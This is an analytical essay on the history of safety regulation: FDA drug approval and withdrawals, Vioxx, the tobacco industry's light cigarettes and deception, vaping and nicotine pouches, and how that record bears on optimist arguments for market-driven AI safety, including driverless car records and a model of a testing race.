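The FDA has been slow to remove drugs too. Oral phenylephrine, a decongestant, went on sale in 1938, and the agency did not announce plans to withdraw it as ineffective until November 2024 (Asimov Press, *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*). Hall (2025), in *The Reason for the Sneezing*, blames a lack of incentive to run studies proving such a drug useless. Its makers would lose sales, and no competitor would gain enough to pay for a trial. The FDA has also not finished reviewing pre-1962 drugs. Its *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision from May 2026 and several cases still open, and those drugs can stay on sale until their cases are decided.

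### Peltzman's case against the 1962 law

Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) argued that the 1962 drug law had done more harm than good. He used the growth of the drug market before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021) gives the result as a fall from 41 new drugs a year to 16. The number of new drugs also fell 54% relative to Britain, which had not passed a similar law.

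Fewer new drugs would be welcome if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs that doctors had been wasting money on such drugs. He reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors, they would prescribe a new drug often at first and less once they had experience with it. For example, if sales at a given price fell from 1 million prescriptions to 600,000, the drop would indicate how far doctors had overrated the drug. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference.

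Seidman summarises the yearly balance:

| Effect on consumers | Peltzman's estimate |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | $100 million gain |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | $300 million to $400 million loss |
| Higher prices from weaker competition | $50 million loss |

The net loss was like a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions. Reason's admiring profile, *Spotlight*, described the largest item as the cost of preventable sickness and death, but Peltzman had inferred it from what people were willing to buy.

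The weakest part of Peltzman's method is its assumption that doctors discover a drug's faults within four years. Panalba was still selling well after twelve years. Peltzman had a partial answer, since drugs the AMA rated ineffective lost market share over time and made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before. At a 1973 Senate hearing, the FDA objected that the number of important new drugs had been steady for 22 years, and Peltzman replied that the agency's ratings of importance were subjective. Seidman quotes a government economist who thought the evidence could not settle the law's overall effect on consumers, and that still seems right. There is much better evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs than there is about what those drugs would have been worth.

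The law probably also affected who developed drugs. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that regulation had raised the cost and risk of developing drugs, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies.

### The drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. He found that Britain had gained many useful ones sooner, with little harm from side effects. The American delay became known as the drug lag. At first the FDA denied that Americans were missing anything important. In 1974 a senior official conceded that some of the drugs sold abroad were improvements, and blamed the standards Congress had set.

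The heart drug practolol was on sale in Britain but not in the United States, and Wardell later estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year by preventing second heart attacks. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and scarred their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. A Norwegian trial published in April 1981 showed that a related drug, timolol, saved lives after a heart attack, and the FDA approved it for that purpose in November. Earlier access to drugs of this type would probably have saved many people, but doctors needed trials to find out which of them to use.

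### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can err by approving a bad drug or by keeping a good one from patients. Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives in its first year and a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people. Approving it now would save an average of 700 lives (900 minus 200). A year of further testing would show which kind of drug it is, but the delay would lead to an average of 700 more deaths.

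An official may still prefer to wait, because approving a bad drug attracts more blame than delaying a good one. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he could not find a single congressional hearing on the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing its approvals were too frequent to count. This difference in blame explains why the FDA might be too cautious, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

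Congress tried to reduce delay with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to finish reviews by set deadlines. Congress's audit office found that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also reported that 3.5% of the drugs approved in the eight years after the act left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.1% in the eight years before. The difference is too small to show that faster review made drugs more dangerous.

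Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access under the act saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm at no more than 56,000 years, based on the drugs submitted under the act that companies later withdrew. This is the best evidence that the FDA had been too slow. But Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers made corrections but stood by their conclusion. More reviewers and shorter waits seem to have helped patients, but rushing the final weeks of a review may have harmed some.

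### Vioxx

A regulator can approve a harmful drug, as the FDA did with the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month review. Merck, its maker, had designed Vioxx to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In March 2000 Merck received the results of a trial in which about 8,000 patients with arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older drug. The Vioxx group had fewer serious stomach problems but 20 heart attacks, compared with 4 in the naproxen group.

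The trial compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen had protected the heart and that Vioxx was harmless. For that to be true, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The table shows what each group knew.

| | What they knew, and when | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | The heart attacks, from March 2000; an internal analysis in April 2001 of trials in people with memory problems, showing 34 deaths on Vioxx and 12 on placebo | Credited naproxen for the difference; did not promptly give the FDA the analysis of deaths |
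| FDA | The heart attacks, from 2000; a less alarming count of the deaths, from July 2001 | Criticised Merck's promotion in September 2001; agreed a new label with Merck in April 2002 |
| Doctors | A journal article in November 2000 that left out three of the heart attacks; published criticism from August 2001 | Many kept prescribing; sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003 |
| Courts | Merck's internal documents, mostly after 2004 | Heard thousands of claims, which Merck settled for $4.85 billion in 2007 |

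Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after its own trial found that patients taking the drug had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those taking a placebo. Its shares fell 27% that day. By then about 20 million Americans had taken the drug. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate assumes that everyone who took the drug faced the risks seen in trials, but even a much smaller number would make Vioxx far deadlier than the 1937 elixir.

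Peter Jüni and colleagues (2004) combined the existing trials and concluded that the danger of Vioxx had been clear by the end of 2000. Merck had the most information and the strongest reason to interpret it in the drug's favor. The FDA had most of the same data but took almost two years to change the label, partly because it had to negotiate the wording. Graham told the Senate that his managers at the FDA had pressed him to soften his findings. Before approval, FDA officials have reason to fear approving a dangerous drug, but afterwards they may be reluctant to admit that they approved one.

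Lawsuits exposed documents that the public would otherwise probably never have seen, but most of the suits came after the harm was done. Merck's Vioxx settlement cost the company less than two years of the drug's sales. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes and further studies for drugs it had already approved.

### Whether approval creates trust

Carpenter, a political scientist, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) and other work that regulation helped to create the modern drug market. Without it, buyers would distrust good drugs, as they distrust good used cars in Akerlof's account. A strict approval process reassures patients and doctors, and makes it worthwhile for companies to pay for trials. Early airlines wanted federal licences for much the same reason. Carpenter thinks approval has these effects only because the FDA has a reputation for rejecting drugs. Javorsky,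 who wants a similar agency for AI, agrees that approval raised trust and investment, and notes that the United States had nearly 59% of the value of the world's biotechnology sector in 2021. High American drug prices and public research money could explain much of that lead.

People also bought medicines eagerly before anyone approved them, as Stanley's customers did. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) makes a related objection using "off-label" prescriptions, in which doctors give an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed. Doctors clearly trust many such treatments. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. Approval is therefore not necessary for people to buy medicines. Carpenter's argument more convincingly explains why companies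 spend so much to find out whether their drugs work.

### One trial instead of two

For decades the FDA generally interpreted the 1962 law as requiring two successful trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. In February 2026, FDA leaders Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one good trial with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory research on how the drug works, would normally be enough. They argue that a second trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years, and that one good trial is worth more than two badly designed ones.

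A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck, and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two (2.5% × 2.5%). How much this difference matters depends on how many of the drugs tested work. The table assumes 1,000 drugs and a 90% chance that a trial detects a real benefit.

| Drugs that work | Trials required | Good drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One | 450 | 12.5 |
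| 500 | Two | 405 | 0.3 |
| 100 | One | 90 | 22.5 |
| 100 | Two | 81 | 0.6 |

If half the drugs work, dropping the second trial means approving 45 more good drugs and about 12 useless ones. If only a tenth work, a fifth of the drugs approved on one trial are useless. Alzheimer's disease, for which nearly every candidate has failed, is closer to the second case. Confirmatory evidence should catch some of these mistakes, but Panalba's defenders also had a plausible explanation for why two antibiotics would be better than one. Prasad and Makary say the FDA may still ask for a second trial when it is unclear how a drug works or when the first trial measured only a short-term or indirect outcome.

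The change may be smaller than it sounds. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes that the law has allowed approval on one trial since 1997, and that single trials already support most cancer drugs. The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills also doubts that the announcement will have much effect, and says Prasad and Makary gave no evidence for the surge in drug development they predict. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials were concerned about how the FDA had developed and announced the policy.

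The FDA has since begun to write the policy into its guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes a June draft that appears to allow one trial to be enough in more circumstances. In a February draft, the agency proposed a separate route for treatments tailored to individual patients, for which a large trial may be impossible. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), the February draft covers therapies with a "plausible mechanism", meaning a good biological reason to expect them to work.

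## Cigarettes, where the harm took decades to appear

Cigarette makers never had to prove their product safe before selling it, a requirement drug companies have faced since 1938. The average American adult smoked about 54 cigarettes in 1900 and more than 4,300 in 1963. Lung cancer usually follows decades of smoking, so deaths rose long after sales did. A reputation premium is a weak restraint on companies when the harm takes that long to appear.

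It was also hard to say who had fallen ill because of smoking. If smokers die of a disease *R* times as often as people who never smoked, the share of smokers' deaths from it that smoking causes is roughly

(*R* − 1) / *R*

In 2000–2010, American men who smoked died of lung cancer at about 25 times the rate of nonsmokers, and of heart disease at about 2.5 times the rate. Smoking therefore accounted for about 96% of these smokers' lung cancer deaths and 60% of their heart disease deaths. This means smoking almost certainly caused any one smoker's lung cancer, but about four in ten smokers who died of heart disease would have died of it anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. Smokers also change brands, so they can rarely blame one company.

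Finally, the customers are addicted. In 2022 about two-thirds of American smokers wanted to stop, half tried, and fewer than one in ten succeeded.

### The cancer scare

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Only 2 of the cancer patients were non-smokers, against 27 of the others. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported similar results from the United States that year, and in 1953 they and Adele Croninger showed that tar from cigarette smoke caused cancer when painted on the backs of mice.

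*Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee, 1985) argues that the market reacted to this news faster than the government did. Calfee, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, blamed his own agency for much of what went wrong. Cigarette advertisements had mentioned coughs and sore throats for decades, but now some companies began to exploit the fear of cancer. Lorillard launched Kent in 1952 with a powerful new filter and promised "real health protection". Philip Morris said its brand "takes the fear out of smoking".

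Such advertising hurt the industry but could still be profitable for a small company. Suppose a campaign frightens 3% of all smokers into quitting and persuades another 2% to switch to Lorillard, which starts with 6% of the market. Lorillard loses about 0.2% of the market from quitting and gains 2% from switching, while its rivals lose almost 5%. The two largest companies, American Tobacco and Reynolds, sold 59% of cigarettes in 1952 and avoided such advertisements.

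Cigarette sales per person fell by 2.8% in 1953 and 6.1% in 1954. They fell by 3.5% in 1964, when the Surgeon General, the government's chief public-health doctor, reported that smoking causes lung cancer. *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market*, an event study of cigarette companies' shares, found that the fear advertising of 1953–54 lowered share prices, while the 1964 report had no significant effect. But newspapers also covered the cancer research heavily in 1953 and 1954, so we can't tell from sales or share prices how much of the decline the advertisements caused.

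Buyers also could not check what they were paying for. Until 1956, the filter in Kent cigarettes contained crocidolite, a form of asbestos that causes cancer.

### The tar derby

In September 1954 the FTC told the companies it would require them to drop health claims they could not prove, including claims about tar and nicotine. It published these rules as guides in 1955. Companies then promoted filters for their taste, and the share of cigarettes with filters rose from 10% in 1954 to about 35% in 1957. Many of the filters removed little from the smoke. Lorillard weakened the filter on its Kent cigarettes so much that by 1957 a Kent gave off more tar than the company's unfiltered Old Gold.

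Consumer Reports exposed this in March 1957 by publishing tar and nicotine measurements for each brand. Reader's Digest published its own figures that summer, and Congress held hearings. The companies began to compete on these numbers, a contest that became known as the tar derby. Average nicotine per cigarette fell from 3.01 milligrams in 1955 to 1.82 in 1959, and tar probably fell roughly in proportion. A few years earlier, the FTC had ruled that large reductions were not feasible and that moderate smoking did no appreciable harm to healthy people.

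Late in 1959 the FTC announced that it would treat any claim of low tar as a health claim and demand proof that smokers benefited. Such proof would have taken many years to collect, and early in 1960 the companies agreed to stop advertising tar and nicotine. The FTC reversed this policy in 1966 and began publishing its own ratings the following year. Calfee concludes that competition was leading companies to warn smokers and improve cigarettes until the government stopped it.

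Calfee makes a good case that small firms will break ranks over safety, and that a rule against unproven claims can suppress useful information. It is less clear that the tar derby protected smokers. According to Peeler's *A Historical Overview*, the companies were advertising tar figures before any standard test existed, though Calfee replies that the main laboratories used sound methods. A more serious problem for his view is that sales per person rose quickly in 1957–59, although the evidence against smoking was stronger than in 1953. Calfee takes this as a sign that fear advertising had discouraged smoking more than news had. But by 1957 worried smokers could switch to a low-tar brand, and some who did might otherwise have quit.

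The derby also depended on outsiders. As with crash tests, companies competed on the numbers only after somebody else had published them.

### How a light cigarette passed the test

The FTC's smoking machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Companies learned to lower its readings by making tiny holes in the paper around the filter, which let in air that diluted the smoke. The machine left the holes open, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers.

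Suppose half of each 35-millilitre puff the machine takes is air from the holes, so it draws 17.5 millilitres of smoke. A smoker who takes a 50-millilitre puff and covers enough holes to reduce the air to a fifth of the puff gets 40 millilitres of smoke. That is more than twice the machine's figure, and more than the machine would draw from a cigarette with no holes.

Smokers do this because they want nicotine, usually without realising that they have changed how they smoke. Smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so people who keep up their nicotine also keep up their tar. The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001) cites company documents showing that the industry expected this by 1961. Companies had found that smokers abandoned brands that actually delivered less nicotine, so they designed cigarettes that gave a low reading on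 the machine but a full dose to a person. In 1975 one company's tests on smokers found that its light and regular cigarettes delivered the same amounts of tar and nicotine.

Independent researchers mostly agree. Calfee himself cites an experiment in which a sevenfold difference in rated nicotine made only a 30–40% difference to the amount smokers absorbed. In the general population, the National Cancer Institute found little or no relationship between a brand's rating and the nicotine its smokers took in.

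The cigarette companies had improved what the test measured, as some carmakers did when they strengthened only the side of the car that the crash test struck. But the carmakers' changes at least protected the driver. The FTC shares the blame for light cigarettes because its ratings made the companies' figures look official.

### Whether the risk of disease fell

Machine-measured tar in American cigarettes fell by more than 60% in the second half of the twentieth century. The table shows how many times more often smokers died of lung cancer than people of the same sex who had never smoked.

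| | 1959–1965 | 1982–1988 | 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 12 | 24 | 25 |
| Women | 3 | 13 | 26 |

Much of the increase among women came from longer smoking histories, since few women had smoked heavily before the Second World War. Longer histories explain less of the increase among men, because male smokers in their sixties had smoked for an average of 44 years in the first period and 46 in the second, though more of them smoked at least two packs a day in the second. If low-tar cigarettes had been much safer, the men's figure should have fallen.

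Some studies did find a benefit from filters or lower tar. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s*, whose lead author advises tobacco companies, calculated that people who smoked only filter cigarettes had 31% less lung cancer than people who smoked only plain ones. *Declining lung cancer mortality of young Australian women despite increased smoking* attributes a fall in deaths to lower tar. The National Cancer Institute objects that many such studies compare people who smoke the same number of cigarettes. Someone who switches from 20 regular cigarettes a day to 25 light ones may be no safer, but these studies would compare that person with someone who smokes 25 regular ones, which makes the light cigarettes look safer.

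In 2004, Jeffrey Harris and colleagues offered a way to reconcile these findings, based on a study of more than 900,000 Americans. Men who smoked high-tar, unfiltered cigarettes were 44% more likely to die of lung cancer than men who smoked medium-tar filter brands. But the risk was about the same for medium-tar, low-tar and very-low-tar brands. Switching from unfiltered cigarettes to the early filter brands may therefore have helped somewhat, while switching to the later "light" cigarettes did not. This partly supports Calfee, who points out that the reductions of the 1950s came from better filters and different tobacco, before ventilation holes became common.

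Even the largest of these benefits was small compared with the benefit of quitting. If a man's risk is 25 times that of someone who never smoked, a 31% cut would still leave it at 17 times.

Filters may also have changed the type of lung cancer that smokers get. Adenocarcinoma, which tends to grow in the outer parts of the lung, has become more common relative to other types. *Diagnosing Lung Cancer* describes a theory that smokers of filter cigarettes inhale more deeply and draw finer particles further into their lungs. The Surgeon General concluded in 2014 that changes in cigarette design since the 1950s had raised the risk of adenocarcinoma, but could not say which changes were responsible.

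### What the companies knew and said

In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at Reynolds, wrote in an internal review that research tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. That December the heads of the main cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm. On 4 January 1954 most of the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, promised to pay for research, and called the public's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

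The research committee the tobacco companies set up paid for real science, but much of it had little to do with whether smoking causes disease. The committee's existence let the companies say for decades that the question was still open. Brown & Williamson described the strategy in a 1969 document: "Doubt is our product." In 1963 the company's chief lawyer had written privately that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they believed it was not.

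Denying that cigarettes were harmful also made it harder for companies to sell safer ones. Their files describe filters that removed particular poisons, and treatments that reduced cancer-causing chemicals in smoke. But as the National Cancer Institute points out, a company that said its existing cigarettes were harmless would have had difficulty advertising a new one as less harmful. In the 1970s Liggett developed a cigarette treated with palladium whose tar caused far fewer tumours in mice, but never sold it. The scientist who led the project later testified that Liggett's lawyers had tried to stop it. Fear of lawsuits seems to have kept this cigarette off the market, even though the threat of being sued is supposed to encourage safer designs.

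The Justice Department sued the companies in 1999 under a law against organised crime. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about disease, addiction, second-hand smoke and light cigarettes. She also accepted evidence of a "gentleman's agreement" not to study smoking and disease in their own laboratories, which some companies secretly broke.

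Calfee argued that agreements to keep quiet about health rarely last without government support, but the cigarette companies' public denials lasted more than forty years. In 1997 Liggett, by then the smallest of the old companies, admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer. Calfee's theory correctly predicted which kind of company would defect, but for most of that time the threat of lawsuits gave every company a reason to stay silent.

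Kessler could not fine the companies or take their past profits, because an appeals court had ruled that the law did not allow it. She banned words such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. After years of appeals, the first corrections appeared in November 2017.

### What reduced smoking

In the mid-1960s, 42% of American adults smoked. In 2025, 9.1% did, according to Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo (2026), in *Early Release of Selected Estimates*. ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026) attributes the decline to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, public education and changing social attitudes, but does not say how much each contributed.

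Information had a modest immediate effect and probably a larger one over time. Kenneth Warner estimated in 1977 that cigarette sales per adult would have been 20% to 30% higher by 1975 without the anti-smoking publicity that began with the 1964 report. His estimate depends on a projected trend, so it has the same weaknesses as Peltzman's projection of road deaths. Anna Aizer and Laura Stroud found that educated women cut their smoking soon after the report and less educated women did not, which opened a gap in health between them. Some smokers switched products. According to *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health*, the Surgeon General and others advised people who would not give up tobacco to try pipes or cigars, and cigar sales boomed.

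The evidence on taxes is better, because states raised them at different times. Most studies find that a 10% rise in price reduces sales by about 4%. The effect may have weakened because the people most willing to quit have already quit. In a 2014 study of recent tax increases, Kevin Callison and Robert Kaestner concluded that a state would have to double its tax to reduce the number of adult smokers by 5%.

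Smoking bans at work had a surprisingly large effect. William Evans, Matthew Farrelly and Edward Montgomery estimated in 1999 that they reduced the share of workers who smoked by 5 percentage points, and the number of cigarettes smoked by those who continued by 10%. The researchers tested whether smokers were simply avoiding workplaces with bans and found little sign of it. Bans also protect nonsmokers directly, which taxes and warning labels do not.

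Lawsuits achieved almost nothing for forty years. Smokers began suing in 1954, and none collected damages until 2001. State governments did better by suing for the cost of treating smokers. In 1998 the companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years and immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack, or about a fifth. Based on how smokers usually respond to price increases, sales should have fallen by about 8%, and the next year they fell by about 6%. The settlement therefore worked much like a tax. The lawsuits also uncovered most of the documents showing what the companies knew.

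These estimates cannot simply be added up, because the measures depended on one another. The evidence is strongest for high taxes and workplace bans, but voters probably would not have accepted either without first learning that smoking kills.

### Snus, vapes and nicotine pouches

Most of the harm from smoking comes from burning tobacco, so products that deliver nicotine without smoke might be safer in the way light cigarettes were claimed to be. Sweden has the longest experience with such products. Many Swedish men have switched from cigarettes to snus, a moist tobacco that users keep under the upper lip. About 8% of Swedes smoked in 2023, compared with 24% across the European Union, and Swedish men have one of the lowest death rates from lung cancer in Europe. The government did not plan the switch, though it taxed snus less heavily than cigarettes. The EU has banned the sale of snus in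 its other member countries since 1992.

Britain has done something similar with vaping. The Office for National Statistics' *Adult smoking habits in the UK* reports that smoking fell from 20.2% of adults in 2011 to 9.8% in 2025, and from 25.7% to 7.2% of people aged 18 to 24. A separate survey for Great Britain found that in 2025, 9.9% of people over 15 vaped and 8.7% smoked.

In the United States, 6.7% of adults vaped in 2025. The American Lung Association notes that smoking fell from 10.8% to 9.9% between 2023 and 2024, while the number of people using tobacco products, which officially include vapes, did not fall. This is consistent with smokers switching to other tobacco products, although the people who stopped smoking may not be the ones who took up something else.

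How much faster smoking has fallen since vapes arrived depends on how the decline is measured. The American smoking rate fell by about 1.7% a year from 1965 to 2010 and by about 5% a year from 2010 to 2025. In percentage points, the annual decline rose only from about 0.5 to 0.7. Taxes and bans were also spreading in the later period.

Randomised trials give clearer answers. A Cochrane review of them, updated in 2025, found that about 10 in 100 smokers quit with nicotine vapes, against about 6 in 100 with patches or gum. A 2024 study by Abigail Friedman, Michael Pesko and Travis Whitacre compared young adults in American states that restricted flavoured vapes with those in states that did not. It found that the restrictions reduced daily vaping by 3.6 percentage points but raised daily smoking by 2.2 points. If that is right, the restrictions probably did more harm than good in this age group,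 because cigarettes are much more dangerous than vapes.

The main argument for restricting vapes is that they attract teenagers who would never have smoked. In 2019 more than a quarter of American high-school students vaped. Goodlede's *U.S. youth smoking hits historic low of 1.4%* reports that in the 2025 national survey 5.2% of young people vaped, 1.7% used nicotine pouches and 1.4% smoked. So the surge in vaping did not produce the generation of smokers that many people had feared, though it did leave some young people addicted to nicotine.

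Competition from less harmful products has probably done more than any new rule to reduce smoking in Sweden, and it may have done the same in Britain since about 2012. But older rules have helped considerably. High cigarette taxes make vapes cheap by comparison, and smoking bans make them more convenient. British health officials also recommend vapes to smokers and limit what they can contain.

American rules sometimes work in the opposite direction. A company must persuade the FDA that a new vape or pouch is appropriate for public health before selling it, while cigarettes that were on sale in February 2007 can stay on sale without that review. Many shops ignore the rule and sell unauthorised vapes, whose contents nobody has checked. The FDA has become somewhat more open to safer products. In 2019 it let one maker of snus advertise that switching from cigarettes to snus lowers the risk of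 lung cancer, the kind of truthful comparison that Calfee thought regulators had suppressed. In January 2025 it authorised 20 Zyn nicotine pouch products.

Vapes have been popular for only about fifteen years, so nobody yet knows what forty years of vaping does to the lungs or heart. But researchers can measure toxic chemicals in the blood and urine of people who vape, and they find far lower levels of many of these chemicals than in smokers. These tests are a better guide than the FTC's machine was, because they measure what people absorb, no matter how they puff.

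## What the record implies for the optimist case about AI

### What the optimists claim

"AI as Normal Technology", a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for relying mainly on market forces to make AI safe, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". It says safety regulation should fill any gaps.

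Part of the optimist case is that companies will try an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot stole paper clips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owner would shut it down long before putting it in charge of anything that mattered. On this view, customers' ordinary caution would weed out dangerous systems without an official test.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that races to the bottom on safety are common, but think such a race ends once regulation makes companies bear the cost of accidents. So they are defending regulated markets, and the record offers them some support. Competition did no measurable harm to overall safety at American airlines or nuclear plants while regulators enforced minimum safety standards.

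Other optimists want less regulation than that. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) argued for "permissionless innovation", or allowing new technology by default unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. They wrote that problems, "if they develop at all, can be addressed later". Thierer and Kevin Frazier, who both work with free-market research groups, made a similar argument in the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026). They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading AI models. They argue mainly that delaying a useful technology leads to deaths that the technology could have prevented, and this could be right even if markets supply too little safety.

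### Driverless cars

The main example in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compares four driverless-car companies. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, expanded cautiously and has the best safety record. Cruise, owned by General Motors, moved faster and did worse. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and critics accuse Tesla of using its customers as testers. Waymo leads the market while Cruise and Uber have left it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think differences in safety helped cause this.

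Regulators had a large part in the failure of both Uber's and Cruise's self-driving car programs. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The state suspended Uber's tests, and the company sold the unit in 2020. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Passengers were still riding in Cruise's cars when California suspended its driverless permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis a year later. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say the suspension was a big part of the reason Cruise fell behind.

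They call the role of regulation "small but helpful", but they also describe a constant threat that a company could lose its licence. Losing a licence can close a business, so the threat is a strong incentive even if officials rarely carry it out. The comparison also covers only four companies, which differed in more than safety. Google's parent could pay for years of testing before Waymo earned much, and caution may partly depend on being able to afford it. More profitable airlines also had fewer accidents.

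Waymo has since grown quickly. According to *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article, it had 22% of the ride-hailing market for trips within San Francisco in late 2025. It completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The company says its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers across 270 million miles. *Regulating Robotaxis* accepts that Waymo's cars are safer in routine driving, although the human figures used for comparison are open to dispute. An earlier independent study found 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo in San Francisco and 15.5 for Uber trips, but human drivers often do not report minor crashes, so the true gap was probably wider.

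Deaths are harder to compare. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, so one or two fatal crashes could change the comparison. Waymo also keeps changing its software, and MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles.

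In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three drove into a closed construction zone near San Francisco and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, but the state called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country. It recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed lanes or fail to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The cars all run much the same software, so a fault in one usually affects the whole fleet.

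Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May, and Sataua reports that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after the company tried to fix the problem. Waymo had its record month for rides between the two restrictions. Passengers may have been right not to worry, given Waymo's low injury rate. But the people most at risk in a construction zone are the workers, who can't put pressure on Waymo by refusing to ride, and the pressure to fix this fault came from the state.

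Tesla's record is much harder to judge. On 3 September 2026 it began carrying paying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the same day NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had done so, including whether it had decided that some standards did not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, NHTSA, 2026). *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in the first two months, but that count means little without the number of miles driven or the severity of the crashes. In October the agency began to consider a petition alleging, so far on the evidence of three videos, that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, NHTSA, 2026).

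Tesla also sells driver-assistance software to ordinary motorists. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes in which the software was reportedly switched on, but the federal records were partly blacked out. A buyer would struggle to compare Tesla with Waymo.

Driverless cars should be among the easiest AI products for markets to make safe, because a crash is immediate and everyone can see whose car it was. Their record supports the view that a careful company can win. But much of what outsiders know about these cars comes from crash reports that the law requires, and state officials took Cruise's cars off the road. The record is therefore evidence for competition combined with licensing and compulsory reporting, much as crash-test ratings are evidence for competition combined with public testing.

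### Whether careful companies win

Competition can also put careful companies at a disadvantage. Askell and colleagues fear a race in which a company that cuts back on testing is more likely to release first, which gives its competitors a reason to cut back too.

Suppose two companies are racing, and the first to release will earn $10 billion and the second $4 billion. If both test thoroughly, or neither does, each has an even chance of winning and earns $7 billion on average. If only one skips testing, it is sure to win. Skipping testing also creates a 10% chance of an accident that does $40 billion of damage, or $4 billion on average. The table shows one company's average earnings in billions of dollars.

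| The company's choice | If its rival tests | If its rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Skip testing, and pay a tenth of any damage | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Skip testing, and pay for all the damage | 6.0 | 3.0 |

If companies pay only a tenth of the damage, each does better by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and earn $6.6 billion, less than the $7 billion they would have earned if both had tested. If they must pay for all of it, testing is always the better choice and the race to the bottom stops. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to achieve this, but it only works if a company that causes a $40 billion accident can pay for it.

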